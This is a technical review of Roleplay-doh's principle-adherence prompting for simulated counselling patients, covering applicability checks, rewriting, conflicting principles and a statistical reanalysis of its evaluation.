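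The benchmark also leaves out constraints whose conditions are false, so it counts rules that a model wrongly skips but not rules that it wrongly enforces. *When Context Misleads (2026)* describes a test for wrongly enforced rules. A model sees several examples that follow one rule and then a question that calls for a different, real-world rule. If it gives the answer that the examples' rule would produce, it has learned that rule but applied it where it doesn't belong.

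The models tested in AGENTIF date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do well when the prompt marks where each rule applies. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) asked models to write documents from an outline that attached constraints to particular sections, such as writing one section in German. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.88. However, the models did not have to judge whether a condition was met, because the outline specified the section for each constraint. *LIFT* also scored each constraint only on its own section, so a model that wrote the next section in German too would not lose points on that constraint.

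### Other ways to handle conditions

Some systems before Roleplay-doh treated choosing the relevant rules as a separate task. *DialGuide (2022)* split following a developer's guidelines into three tasks: retrieving those relevant to the conversation, writing a response that follows them, and verifying that it does. Roleplay-doh instead shows GPT-4 every principle before it drafts a response, then decides which ones apply after the draft is written.

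*Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) describes a more detailed applicability check, built for customer-service agents in a framework called Parlant. Every rule has the form "When X, then Y". Before the agent replies, a model restates each rule and scores how strongly it applies from 1 to 10, and the agent follows the rules that score 6 or more. Roleplay-doh's checker works in the opposite order, giving its answers before its reasons.

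Parlant also tracks whether the agent has already carried out a rule. For example, two rules might apply when a customer is ordering a pizza: offer a two-for-one deal, and never recommend pineapple. The agent should make the offer once but avoid pineapple for the whole order. The model therefore classifies each action as one-off or continuous and checks whether each one-off action has already happened. If it has, the rule applies again only after its condition stops being true and then becomes true again.

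Roleplay-doh has no such step. The checker reads the whole conversation, so a breathing exercise suggested ten messages ago could still count as a suggested activity. The student might then have to keep agreeing to it.

Agents using Parlant's structured questions passed 90.2% of 87 test scenarios, while agents that replied without a reasoning step passed 81.5%. But Karov and colleagues changed the reasoning throughout the system, so the result doesn't show how much the applicability scores contributed.

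The method could also decide whether a principle applies from the request alone. *PReMISE (2026)* counts a criterion as relevant if some response to the request could demonstrably succeed or fail on it. This would solve the problem with the cheerful patient, because the principle about feeling overwhelmed would count as relevant whenever a reply could express that feeling. But the checker would then have to decide how to score a draft that avoids the feeling.

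Some methods also use N/A both when the condition is false and when the checker can't determine whether it's true. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a toolkit for scoring text with language models, has a separate "cannot assess" verdict for cases with too little information. The user chooses whether such a question drops out of the score or counts against the response. In Roleplay-doh, a checker that can't determine whether a remark was encouraging has to choose one of the three ordinary answers.

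Some other methods have no N/A option. Constitutional AI chose principles at random for its rounds of revision, whether or not they were relevant to the request. *Reflect* scores a response from 1 to 5 on each principle, which leaves it unclear what score to give when a principle doesn't apply. For example, if a user asks how to boil an egg and the principle is about referring people to human experts, a response with no referral could get a 5 because it does nothing wrong or a 1 because the referral is missing. *QA-LIGN* avoids this problem by letting its judge mark a question as not applicable.

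### Writing new principles for each input

Zhan, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *SPRI*, try to avoid inapplicable principles altogether by having a model write new ones for every input. The method uses two models, a base model that writes and a critic that scores, and has two stages:

1. The base model reads the user's input and writes principles for responding to it, usually after seeing one or more example principles. The critic comments on how well they suit the input and scores them from 1 to 5. The base model revises them until they score at least 4 or it reaches a limit of four rounds.
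2. The base model writes a response guided by the final principles. The critic scores the response against them, and the base model revises it under the same stopping rule.

The applicability check doesn't disappear. It moves to the first stage, where the critic has to judge whether the principles suit the input.

Zhan and colleagues tested SPRI on 30 Reddit posts by people in distress. The task was to help each person see their situation differently, which psychologists call cognitive reappraisal. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10 on how closely it followed principles written by clinical psychologists. SPRI's base model received one of those principles as an example.

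| Base model | No principles | SPRI | SPRI without the expert example | Experts' principles | One irrelevant principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.90 | 8.00 | 7.67 | 8.67 | 2.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.77 | 8.17 | 7.77 | 8.53 | 6.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.10 | 7.90 | 7.73 | 8.33 | 6.07 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.53 | 8.03 | 7.60 | 8.17 | 2.80 |

Responses scored higher with SPRI than with no principles for all four models, and higher still with the experts' own principles. Much of SPRI's gain came from the expert example, without which its average advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. The scoring favoured the experts' principles because GPT-4 measured how closely responses followed them.

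The last column gives some idea of how much enforcing the wrong principle can harm responses. Zhan and colleagues replaced the tailored principles with one drawn at random from six general principles unrelated to the task. All four models did worse than with no principles, two of them much worse. This is an extreme case, because the irrelevant principle was the only guidance, whereas a simulated patient would also have several applicable principles.

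In a second test, SPRI generated scoring criteria for 695 varied tasks, and a model used them to rate responses. With GPT-4o mini, the ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.472, compared with 0.416 for the best set of fixed criteria and 0.550 for criteria people wrote for each task.

Zhan and colleagues also trained models on SPRI's responses and tested them on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Llama 3.1 8B, which had not previously been trained to follow instructions, rose from 45% to 56%. But a version of Mistral 7B that had already been trained to follow instructions fell from 66% to at best 58%.

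SPRI suits tasks where nobody has written down what a good response requires. A counsellor building a simulated patient usually knows what they want. If the principles changed with every message, the counsellor would have no fixed list to read, correct or delete from.

### The missing test

Louie and colleagues never tested a version of the method that lacked only the applicability check, which lets the checker answer N/A. The reduced versions they tested left out question rewriting, the questions that GPT-4 adds, or all the modules at once. They also don't report how often the checker answered N/A or how often it was right. How much this step contributes to the results is therefore unknown.

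A simple, direct test would be to run the full method with and without N/A on the same drafts, while counsellors record which conditions hold. The researchers could then count the principles wrongly skipped and wrongly enforced, and compare the replies.

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) comes closest to such a test, although its system selects rules before writing instead of checking a draft afterwards. The system splits a long document, such as a style guide, into rules that each have a condition and an action. A model decides, in a separate call for each rule, whether the input satisfies the condition. The writing model then sees only the actions of the rules that apply.

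One task was to rewrite 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased, using more than 100 rules from the site's neutrality policy. DeepSeek-V4 fixed 68.2% of the sentences when given only the rules selected as applicable and 63.5% when given all the rules, a difference of about five sentences. A smaller Qwen model fixed 64.5% and 62.6%, a difference of about two sentences. On a test of Python coding style, selecting rules made almost no difference.

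The wording of the applicability question mattered about as much as asking one at all. When Sun and colleagues asked whether a rule was relevant to the input, rather than whether the input satisfied the rule's condition, the model selected about 34 rules per sentence instead of 22, and the share of sentences fixed fell from 68.2% to 63.6%. Supplying every rule worked at least as well. Roleplay-doh's checker also judges relevance, but a broad reading of "relevant" there would produce fewer N/A answers rather than add rules to the prompt.

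Vague conditions caused similar trouble. The system normally rewrites conditions like "when appropriate" into ones that a model can judge. On questions about basketball's rules for player contracts and trades, skipping this step raised the number of rules selected from 14 to 34 and lowered accuracy from 35.9% to 29.2%. Roleplay-doh's question rewriting has no equivalent step, so a counsellor's vague condition, such as "when expressing reluctance or uncertainty", is still vague when it reaches the checker.

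## How is the response checked and rewritten?

Each reply from the patient takes three calls to the same version of GPT-4, one to draft it and two to check it. Louie and colleagues name the checking calls Stage 1 and Stage 2.

| Call | What GPT-4 receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The patient's description, the constitution and the conversation so far | One reply |
| Stage 1 | The constitution, the counsellor's latest message and the draft | Adherence questions, plus up to four extra criteria with reasons for them |
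| Stage 2 | The questions and extra criteria, the patient's description, the conversation, the latest message and the draft | Answers, justifications, the final reply and reasons for it |

In the draft call, GPT-4 has to continue a written conversation as the patient would. It is not told in its system prompt that it is the patient, because early tests suggested that such an instruction made it more likely to slip out of the role and answer as an AI assistant.

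The researchers split the checking into two stages to keep the inputs short enough for reliable answers. They also considered dividing the principles among several parallel calls, but decided after testing that two stages were enough. They give no figures from these tests.

Later work suggests that further splitting would help. In *RubricEval* (2026), as in Huynh and colleagues' tests, models judge a checklist more accurately with one call per item, though at a much higher cost. One likely reason is that the items affect one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) says that a judge should ideally give the same verdict on a criterion whichever other criteria share the call. If GPT-4 doesn't do this, a criterion it added in Stage 1 could change its answer about a principle the counsellor wrote. But with one call per item, a patient with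 ten questions would need ten checking calls for every reply while the trainee waits.

### The criteria that GPT-4 adds

In Stage 1, GPT-4 can add up to two general criteria and up to two specific ones, which address faults in the draft as a reply to the counsellor's message. For example, if the draft ignores a question, GPT-4 can add the criterion that the reply should answer every question in the message. It should add no specific criteria if the draft seems appropriate, and none of the criteria it adds may contradict the counsellor's principles.

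GPT-4 writes a specific criterion only when it thinks it has found a fault in the draft, so it will probably answer "no" to that criterion in Stage 2 and rewrite the reply. It can still overrule a mistaken criticism in Stage 2, because it now sees the description and the conversation.

General criteria may lead to far fewer revisions than detailed ones. Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR-SAFE*, describe a similar system for AI counsellors, in which a judge model either approves each reply or sends it back for revision. A judge with general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy sent back 0.39% of replies, while one with a detailed clinical scoring guide sent back 32.67%. The second judge may not have been right each time, but the results suggest that a modern model's replies nearly always pass a general check.

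Louie and colleagues also forbid GPT-4 to assume anything about how the patient or the counsellor should behave. Their example of a bad criterion is that the patient should appreciate the counsellor's help. Without this ban, GPT-4 could add such a criterion, and the rewrite would bring back the agreeable patient that the counsellors had complained about.

The ban is hard to apply consistently. Even the criterion that a reply should answer every question suits a fairly cooperative patient, and 14 of the 25 patients in the main study had principles to be concise or not to share too much. A counsellor may also have put a trait like "not talkative" in the patient's description, which is not in GPT-4's input in Stage 1. GPT-4 could then treat a deliberate evasion as a fault.

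### The instructions for rewriting

In Stage 2, GPT-4 writes its answers, then its justifications, then the final reply, and then its reasons for that reply. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the justifications can guide the final reply but come too late to improve the answers. In *Reflect*, the model also writes its critique before the revision. Bell and colleagues call this order crucial because it lets the critique shape the new response rather than just justify it afterwards.

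Louie and colleagues revised the rewriting instructions many times. Each one seems to counter a particular failure:

| Instruction | Failure it counters |
|---|---|
| Don't paraphrase the draft; the new reply may be very different | GPT-4 reworded the draft and kept the fault |
| Don't make the reply longer or more coherent unless a criterion requires it | GPT-4 made replies wordy and orderly, even when the principles called for the opposite |
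| Stay consistent with the patient's description and the conversation | A free rewrite can contradict facts about the patient |
| Show feelings indirectly instead of naming them | Patients announced their feelings, which counsellors found unrealistic |
| Don't open with a greeting in the middle of a conversation | A pilot patient began a later reply with "Hi, A" |
| Return the draft if no new reply is possible | GPT-4 might otherwise force a change that makes the reply worse |

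The researchers report seeing the paraphrasing and the added length and coherence in their tests. They don't explain the other instructions, so those entries are inferences from the pilot and the counsellors' comments.

Some of the instructions have drawbacks. For example, if a draft's only fault is one forbidden word, the safest repair is to replace that word, but the ban on paraphrasing pushes GPT-4 towards a larger change that could introduce another fault.

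The instruction about feelings is effectively a hidden principle that the counsellor can't see or delete. It doesn't suit every patient, since one of the lonely patients in the pilot was supposed to be openly self-critical and say things like "I'm no good". It also applies only to rewritten replies, so the same patient might name a feeling in one reply and only hint at it in the next.

### One reply from start to finish

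Suppose a counsellor creates a patient who is a nurse. She has slept badly since she moved to night shifts in March, and she has contacted a counselling service because her sister insisted. Her constitution has three principles:

- Use no more than two sentences and avoid clinical terms such as "insomnia".
- When the counsellor praises you, play down the praise.
- Don't ask the counsellor for advice.

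The counsellor asks what she does when she gets home from a shift and how long she takes to fall asleep. GPT-4's draft is "My insomnia is awful. It takes about three hours."

In Stage 1, GPT-4 splits the compound principle, keeps the conditional one whole and adds two criteria of its own. The standing question about consistency is already in the Stage 2 prompt. A correct check would give these answers:

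| Question | Where it comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response consistent with the conversation? | Standing question | yes |
| Does the response use no more than two sentences? | First principle | yes |
| Does the response avoid clinical terms such as "insomnia"? | First principle | no |
| Did the counsellor praise the patient? If so, does the response play down the praise? | Second principle | N/A |
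| Does the response avoid asking for advice? | Third principle | yes |
| Is the response relevant to the counsellor's message? | General criterion | yes |
| Does the response answer both of the counsellor's questions? | Specific criterion | no |

Two answers are "no", so GPT-4 has to write a new reply. A good one would be "Telly on, curtains shut, and three hours later I'm still staring at the ceiling." It answers both questions in one sentence, uses no clinical term and conveys her frustration without naming it. It leaves out any reaction to praise because the counsellor gave none.

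Another rewrite could easily be worse. "My sleep is awful. It takes about three hours" removes the forbidden word but otherwise only paraphrases the draft, and it still doesn't describe what she does when she gets home. A four-sentence reply covering the toast, the television and the three hours in bed would answer both questions but break the two-sentence limit, which the draft had met.

### One rewrite or several?

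Roleplay-doh would show the trainee either of those bad rewrites, because no step checks the new reply. GPT-4 has to explain why the new reply is better than the draft, but only after writing it, and the reply is shown even if the explanation is weak. The instruction to return the draft doesn't help much, because it applies only when GPT-4 can't produce a new reply, and it nearly always can.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that revision can introduce new violations. In their example, a user asks where to buy a gun, and the model revises its answer because it covered too few cultural perspectives. The revision adds them but lengthens the answer from 68 words to 115, although another principle is to answer concisely.

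One remedy is to check the new response and rewrite it again if necessary. *Reflect* allows this but uses one cycle in all its experiments because that was often enough for constitutions of 5 to 12 principles. It also adapts the Self-Refine loop to constitutions and compares the two methods using GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the average number of tokens per response and the violation rate, which is the share of response-and-principle pairs that GPT-4.1 judged to be violations.

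| Method | Tokens, 12 unusual principles | Violation rate | Tokens, three familiar principles | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prompting | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
| *Reflect*, one cycle | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Adapted Self-Refine, full loop | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

With the unusual principles, one round of Self-Refine removed most of the violations, and the full loop removed a few more but used nearly three times as many tokens. The model already followed the familiar principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) almost perfectly. With these, the Self-Refine loop left slightly more violations than single-pass prompting, 0.60% compared with 0.27%. If this test used 500 prompts, like the main experiments, those rates correspond to nine and four violations out of 1,500.

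Kim and colleagues measured the effect of each extra round of revision in *PAIR-SAFE*. Without revision, 69.0% of conversations met their quality standard. This rose to 77.3% with one revision per reply, 83.9% with up to two, 86.7% with up to three and 87.8% with up to four. By these figures, the first revision supplied less than half of the total gain and the second about a third, although Kim and colleagues write that most of the gain came from the first. Average scores on the clinical scale, however, hardly improved after the first revision.

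These results come from the judge model that the system is built around, so they may partly reflect replies tailored to that judge. A clinician on the team compared 48 replies before and after revision and found 30 better, 8 much the same and 10 worse. Some revisions replaced an open question with a supportive statement, which made the reply smoother but gave the client less reason to talk. Revision could similarly make a simulated patient less awkward or difficult than it should be, and more rounds would increase that risk.

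A loop also depends on the model's ability to act on feedback. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from the ability to find faults. They asked 19 models for texts that met requirements a program could check, such as an exact length or specific words in certain positions. After each attempt, the program listed every remaining fault, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

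Depending on the type of demand, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier attempt. Weaker recent models therefore behave much like GPT-4, which tended to paraphrase a faulty draft, while the strongest nearly always make the correction. Many models kept getting closer to an exact length in later rounds, but made most of their progress on required words in the first few. Principles like "sound sceptical" are harder to test in this way because no program can list exactly what is wrong.

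### A "no" or a low score?

Methods also differ in what triggers a rewrite. Roleplay-doh rewrites after a single "no", while *Reflect* scores each principle from 1 to 5 and revises if any score is below 3. A threshold lets the deployer decide how serious a fault must be, but it can let a clear omission pass. In the gun example, the model gives the draft a 3, the lowest passing score, for asking clarifying questions, although the draft contains none, and neither does the revision. If the model had been asked whether the response requests the missing location, the correct answer would clearly have been "no".

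The threshold also needs a justification. Kim and colleagues used human counselling sessions that trained annotators had labelled as high or low quality, and set each threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores. For empathy, the averages were 3.62 and 2.07, so the threshold was about 2.85. Few deployers have labelled examples like these. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues stopped using scores because they were hard to calibrate. Instead, they had the model reason briefly and then choose between KEEP and REVISE.

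### When principles conflict

Repeated rewriting won't help if the principles contradict each other. A participant in the ConstitutionMaker study wrote conflicting principles for a holiday-planning chatbot. He asked for dog-friendly hotels in the San Francisco Bay Area, got three, and added the principle "Provide >= 10 recommendations." Later he asked the bot which option it recommended, and it listed the good points of all of them. He wanted a decision, so he added a principle to give only one recommendation when he asked for one. According to Petridis and colleagues, the bot then alternated between the two principles.

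If *n* is the number of recommendations in a response, the principles require *n* ≥ 10 and *n* = 1 whenever the user asks for a recommendation. Every possible response fails at least one question:

| Recommendations in the response | At least ten? | Only one? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes |
| 0, or 2 to 9 | no | no |
| 10 or more | yes | no |

Principle-adherence prompting would make a conflict between principles worse. If the draft had ten recommendations, the check would return a "no" and the rewrite might cut them to one, which breaks the other principle. If the draft had one, the rewrite might expand it to ten. Either way, the user would pay for extra calls and get the opposite fault. A loop that ran until every answer was "yes" would never stop, so any loop needs a limit.

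Some principles look incompatible but can be satisfied together. *SEIF* (2026) counts constraints as conflicting only if no possible output satisfies them all, so difficulty or a tight word limit is not enough. One lonely patient in the Roleplay-doh pilot had to keep replies to three sentences and give specific details about feeling lonely. A reply such as "Everyone went for drinks on Friday. Nobody asked me" would satisfy both principles.

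The participant's aims were also compatible, since he probably wanted many options when exploring and one when deciding. If the first principle began "When I ask for a list of options", the applicability check could mark it N/A when he asked for a decision. Where a condition is missing, adding it is the best remedy because it keeps both principles.

**Priorities** settle conflicts that no condition can remove. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, assigns each section one of five levels of authority, and a rule from a higher level overrides one from a lower level. A deployer could rank the principles in the same way and have the checker mark the lower one N/A when a response can't satisfy both. The order of principles in Roleplay-doh doesn't indicate priority. Ranking doesn't resolve conflicts between rules of equal rank, and many rules in a long document share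 a rank.

**Weights** allow finer trade-offs. If the principle about giving one recommendation has a weight of 70 and a conflicting principle has 30, a response with one recommendation scores 0.7 and a response with ten scores 0.3. The system can choose the first if it accepts the best available score instead of rewriting after every "no". Weights also let several minor principles together outweigh a major one, which strict priorities never allow. This may be reasonable for style but is dangerous for safety.

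Both remedies require someone to know that the conflict exists, and the model's replies may not reveal it. *Arbiter* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose instructions contained both "ALWAYS use TodoWrite" and "NEVER use TodoWrite". The agent picks one, so it behaves inconsistently but produces no visible error. *ConInstruct* (2025) grades models on whether they acknowledge a conflict in their instructions when they respond. A simulated patient can't do that without leaving the role, so any warning would have to go to the counsellor separately.

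### Finding conflicts beforehand

Petridis and colleagues suggest having a language model compare the principles in pairs and propose a solution when two conflict. A constitution of *k* principles has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten principles need only 45 comparisons. They also suggest drawing a diagram of the paths a conversation can take, so the author can see which principles apply at each point.

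For long documents, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, developed a more elaborate method. They describe each rule by a condition *P* and a required behaviour *Q*. Two rules of equal authority conflict if there is a possible situation *s* such that

*P*₁(*s*) and *P*₂(*s*) both hold, but no response satisfies both *Q*₁(*s*) and *Q*₂(*s*),

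even after the surrounding text, with its exceptions and examples, has had its say. For the holiday chatbot, *s* is any message that asks for a recommendation.

They extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec, enough to form 81,810 pairs, and sorted related rules into 32 groups. Claude Opus 5 then searched each group five times for conflicts. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why no response could satisfy both rules, and show that nothing nearby in the document resolved the problem. It reported 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. The total cost was about $56.

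In one confirmed case, a developer's program requests only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule forbids comments when a program will read the output, but another requires the model to point out false premises.

Requiring evidence made most of the difference. When Xie and colleagues gave the model the same groups and asked for conflicts without requiring evidence, it reported 221, of which three were real. When they gave it the whole document in one prompt, it reported 16, none of them real. Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the five confirmed cases don't show how many the method missed.

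A model can overlook a conflict between rules even in a short list. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a test with twelve rules for writing code. The researchers wrote a directly opposing rule for each and asked two models which existing rules it contradicted. One model found nine of the eleven conflicts that mattered for the tasks, and the other found five. Both models also missed a less obvious conflict in all five attempts, but rerunning the code on a saved input exposed it immediately because the program crashed.

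A counsellor could do something similar by replaying saved messages to the simulated patient after adding a principle. If the answer to one question turns to "no" whenever the answer to another turns to "yes", the principles behind them probably conflict.

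## Did the method improve adherence in its own evaluation?

Louie and colleagues tested principle-adherence prompting on 40 turns from the main study's conversations between counsellors and their simulated patients. They chose turns that showed one of the errors from the pilot: an unmet demand, an awkward reply or a misapplied condition. Five versions of the system then wrote the patient's reply for each turn. One was single-pass prompting, one was the full method, and three left out parts of the checking.

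Three expert counsellors ranked the five replies to each turn separately on consistency with the patient's description and the conversation, on following the principles, and overall. They saw the replies in random order and could give several the same rank. They also marked each reply as awkward or not. The evaluation compared each version with single-pass prompting and took the majority verdict.

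### Results on the faulty turns

| Full method against single-pass prompting, 40 faulty turns | Wins | Losses | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the principles | 14 (35%) | 2 (5%) | 24 | 0.004 |
| Consistency | 14 (35%) | 4 (10%) | 22 | 0.03 |
| Overall | 12 (30%) | 6 (15%) | 22 | 0.24 |

Louie and colleagues give only the percentages of wins and losses. The counts here are calculated from those percentages, and the p-values come from a two-sided sign test that isn't in their paper. The test ignores ties and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if wins and losses were equally likely. That probability is about 4 in 1,000 for 14 wins and 2 losses, and about 1 in 4 for 12 wins and 6 losses.

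The test also assumes that the turns are independent, but some of the 40 turns must share a patient because the counsellors made only 25 patients with principles. The true p-values are therefore probably somewhat higher. The result for following the principles is strong enough to hold despite this, but the overall result was already weak.

More than half of the comparisons were ties, even though the turns were chosen because something had gone wrong. Some of the errors were awkward replies that broke no principle, so ties on adherence were likely there. The researchers also generated new replies for every version, so the new draft may not have repeated the original mistake. In other cases, the checker may have missed the mistake or the rewrite may have kept it. The published results don't show how many ties each explanation accounts for.

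The turns also favoured the method, because Louie and colleagues selected them using the same error categories that the method was designed to fix. But they had refined the prompts on 20 errors from the pilot stage, so they weren't testing the method on the examples they had used to build it.

### What "30%" means

The paper's abstract reports "30% improvements in response quality and principle following". For principle following, the 30% is the full method's win rate minus its loss rate (35% − 5%). The full method won on 14 of the 40 turns and lost on 2.

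The counsellors ranked replies and didn't count violations, so the figure doesn't mean that there were 30% fewer violations. A reply that breaks one principle ranks above a reply that breaks two, and two replies that each break one may tie. We therefore can't tell from the rankings how many replies followed every principle, with or without the check.

The figure fits "response quality" less well, because the same subtraction gives 25 points for consistency and only 15 for the overall ranking. The full method won 30% of the overall comparisons, but that percentage doesn't subtract the 15% it lost.

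### Ordinary turns

Testing on turns chosen for their errors overstates how often responses need fixing, so Louie and colleagues repeated the comparison on 50 turns picked at random from the same study.

| Full method against single-pass prompting, 50 random turns | Wins | Losses | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the principles | 7 (14%) | 2 (4%) | 41 | 0.18 |
| Consistency | 7 or 8 (15%) | 1 (2%) | 41 or 42 | 0.07 or 0.04 |
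| Overall | 9 (18%) | 2 (4%) | 39 | 0.07 |

The published win rate for consistency can't be exact, because 15% of 50 is seven and a half.

On 34 of the 50 turns, all five versions gave the same reply, so the researchers recorded a tie without asking anyone to rank them. The full method evidently left those drafts unchanged. It must have rewritten at least 11 of the other 16, because a reply can only win or lose if it differs from the draft, and the overall ranking has 11 wins and losses combined. The method therefore rewrote 22–32% of the 50 drafts, slightly more than the 20% of responses that were weak in the pilot, which suggests that the checker didn't send many good drafts for rewriting.

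On these turns, the method increased adherence by a net 10 percentage points, a third of the figure in the abstract. In a conversation with 17 replies from the patient, as in the pilot, that would mean about 2.4 replies that follow the principles better and 0.7 that follow them worse. The method would also need 34 extra calls to GPT-4.

The random turns alone have too few wins and losses to show much. If no turn appears in both sets, the combined totals are 21 wins to 4 losses for following the principles (p ≈ 0.001) and 21 to 8 overall (p ≈ 0.02). This is reasonable evidence that when counsellors preferred one version of a reply, they usually preferred the new one.

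### Which parts of the method helped?

The researchers used the three reduced versions to test which steps matter. One skipped question rewriting, and another skipped the criteria that GPT-4 adds. The third, which the researchers call "Naive", gave GPT-4 the principles, the patient's description, the conversation and the draft in one call and asked it to evaluate the draft and rewrite it if necessary.

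The full method had the best win-loss record for both consistency and following the principles. The naive version, which simply asked GPT-4 to look over its draft, mostly tied with single-pass prompting, even on the faulty turns.

| Version | Awkward replies on the 40 faulty turns |
|---|---|
| Single-pass prompting | 6 (15%) |
| Naive | 3 (7.5%) |
| No question rewriting | 3 (7.5%) |
| No added criteria | 6 (15%) |
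| Full method | 1 (2.5%) |

Differences of three replies in 40 are too small to rank the steps by how much they helped. Louie and colleagues attribute the drop in awkward replies to the added criteria, because the version without them did no better than single-pass prompting. But the naive version also lacked the added criteria, and it produced only three awkward replies.

Even the fall from six awkward replies to one could be due to chance. A sign test gives p ≈ 0.06 if the full method's one awkward reply came on a turn where the draft was also awkward, and p ≈ 0.13 if it didn't. On the random turns, the counsellors found no awkward replies from any version, so there were none for the method to fix.

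The naive version also lacked the full method's rewriting instructions, such as to show feelings indirectly and not to paraphrase the draft. Its many ties may therefore have come from GPT-4 rewording faulty drafts without fixing them.

These instructions could also explain part of the gain over single-pass prompting. One counsellor in the main study said that patients "don't state a feeling such as 'I feel hopeless'" but show it in how they speak. That counsellor would like a rewrite that hides the feeling, whether or not the draft had broken a principle. Louie and colleagues didn't try putting the same instructions in the single-pass prompt, which would have shown how much the instructions contribute without any checking.

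The other two reduced versions are more informative, provided that they kept the full rewriting instructions, as seems likely. If so, their weaker results suggest that the questions and the added criteria helped, but don't show whether the applicability check did.

### Why did experts sometimes prefer the less compliant reply?

On the faulty turns, the full method lost two comparisons on following the principles but six on overall ranking. One counsellor explained an overall ranking by writing that a reply ranked third for following the principles still "feels like the most realistic response in this scenario". Louie and colleagues conclude that the overall rankings were subjective and unpredictable.

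The agreement between the counsellors suggests otherwise. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Agreement (α) on the full method | Faulty turns | Random turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following the principles | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Consistency | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Overall | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In both sets, the counsellors agreed more on which reply was better overall than on which one followed the principles. Values of α for different questions aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how varied the answers are. Still, if the overall rankings had only reflected personal taste, agreement on them should have been the lowest of the three.

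The 14 wins to 2 still count as evidence despite the low agreement on principles, since random disagreement should produce about as many losses as wins. But even experts with the principles in front of them often reached different verdicts, which shows how hard adherence is to judge. There may be no single right answer for the checker to find.

A counsellor might prefer a less compliant reply for several reasons. A principle is one counsellor's summary of how one patient behaves, and it leaves out when the patient would behave differently. Suppose the principle is to doubt a suggested activity and name a practical obstacle. The draft "Maybe. I'd have to see" contains no obstacle, so the method might replace it with "I doubt it'd help, and I work evenings." The second reply complies, but a counsellor might find the first more lifelike, especially if the patient has already named an obstacle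 in each of the last three replies. Because the method checks each reply separately, it pushes the patient to show every applicable trait every time.

Counsellors also disagree about what is realistic. The creator of one patient thought it talked "like an actual person would" once it had principles. An outside counsellor who read the transcripts found that version too formulaic and robotic, and preferred the one without principles.

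However, the evidence for a gap between compliance and preference comes from very few turns. The gap did not appear on the random turns, where the full method did slightly better overall (nine wins to two) than on following the principles (seven wins to two).

### How counsellors rated the whole patients

The main study compared patients with and without principles. Each of the 25 counsellors wrote a case description, talked for 10 minutes with a patient based on it alone, and then spent 30 minutes talking with a second version while adding principles. On a seven-point scale, they rated the first version's authenticity 5.24 on average and the second's 6.04. Their average rating of the patient's readiness for use in training rose from 5.16 to 5.80.

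These counsellors knew which patient used their own principles, and they always met it second. Louie and colleagues therefore had five of them judge transcripts of all 25 pairs in random order. The gains were smaller but still statistically significant on four of the six measures. Authenticity, for example, rose from 5.32 to 5.63. There was little agreement among the five on which patient was better, with α between 0.05 and 0.23.

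The judges also rated how hard the patient made it to give support, which matters if trainees are to practise with difficult cases. The average was only 2.13 without principles and 2.35 with them, and the difference wasn't significant. The patients did become less talkative, as their replies averaged 177 tokens without principles and 120 with them.

These results don't isolate the effect of the checking steps. The first patient had no principles to check, while the second probably had both the principles and the checks, since the final version of the tool included them. The checks also didn't ensure full adherence. One counsellor said that the patient "didn't always follow" feedback, and that the tool kept producing principles too similar to the feedback already given.

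### Later uses

Louie and colleagues chose GPT-4o for their later study of novice counsellors partly for its ability to follow the experts' principles. They describe each simulated patient as a prompt containing a scenario and principles, and don't mention any calls to check the responses. Between 88 and 92 of the 94 novices rated each patient as authentic. If the patients ran without checks, putting the principles in one prompt was enough to make the patients convincing to novices.

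In the same study, the share of replies showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points among novices who practised without feedback, though unsuitable suggestions also became less common. The researchers suggest that the novices learned from how the patients reacted. The patients met suggestions with scepticism, as their principles required, but responded to empathetic and unempathetic replies in much the same way. An adherence check would not detect this problem, because patients can follow all their principles and still teach poorly if the principles leave out something important.

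Other teams have used Roleplay-doh as a baseline for their own systems. In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on 3,042 real conversations related to depression and compared it with GPT-4o running the principle-adherence steps on every turn. Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students talked with both and rated the trained model higher on all five measures, though not every difference was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues found the Roleplay-doh replies in their sample conversations repetitive, long and typical of an AI. This may be a limit of rewriting with the same model, since GPT-4o writes the new reply in much the same style as the draft. But the experts didn't first refine the simulated patients with their own feedback, so the test left out the part of Roleplay-doh that draws on a counsellor's knowledge.

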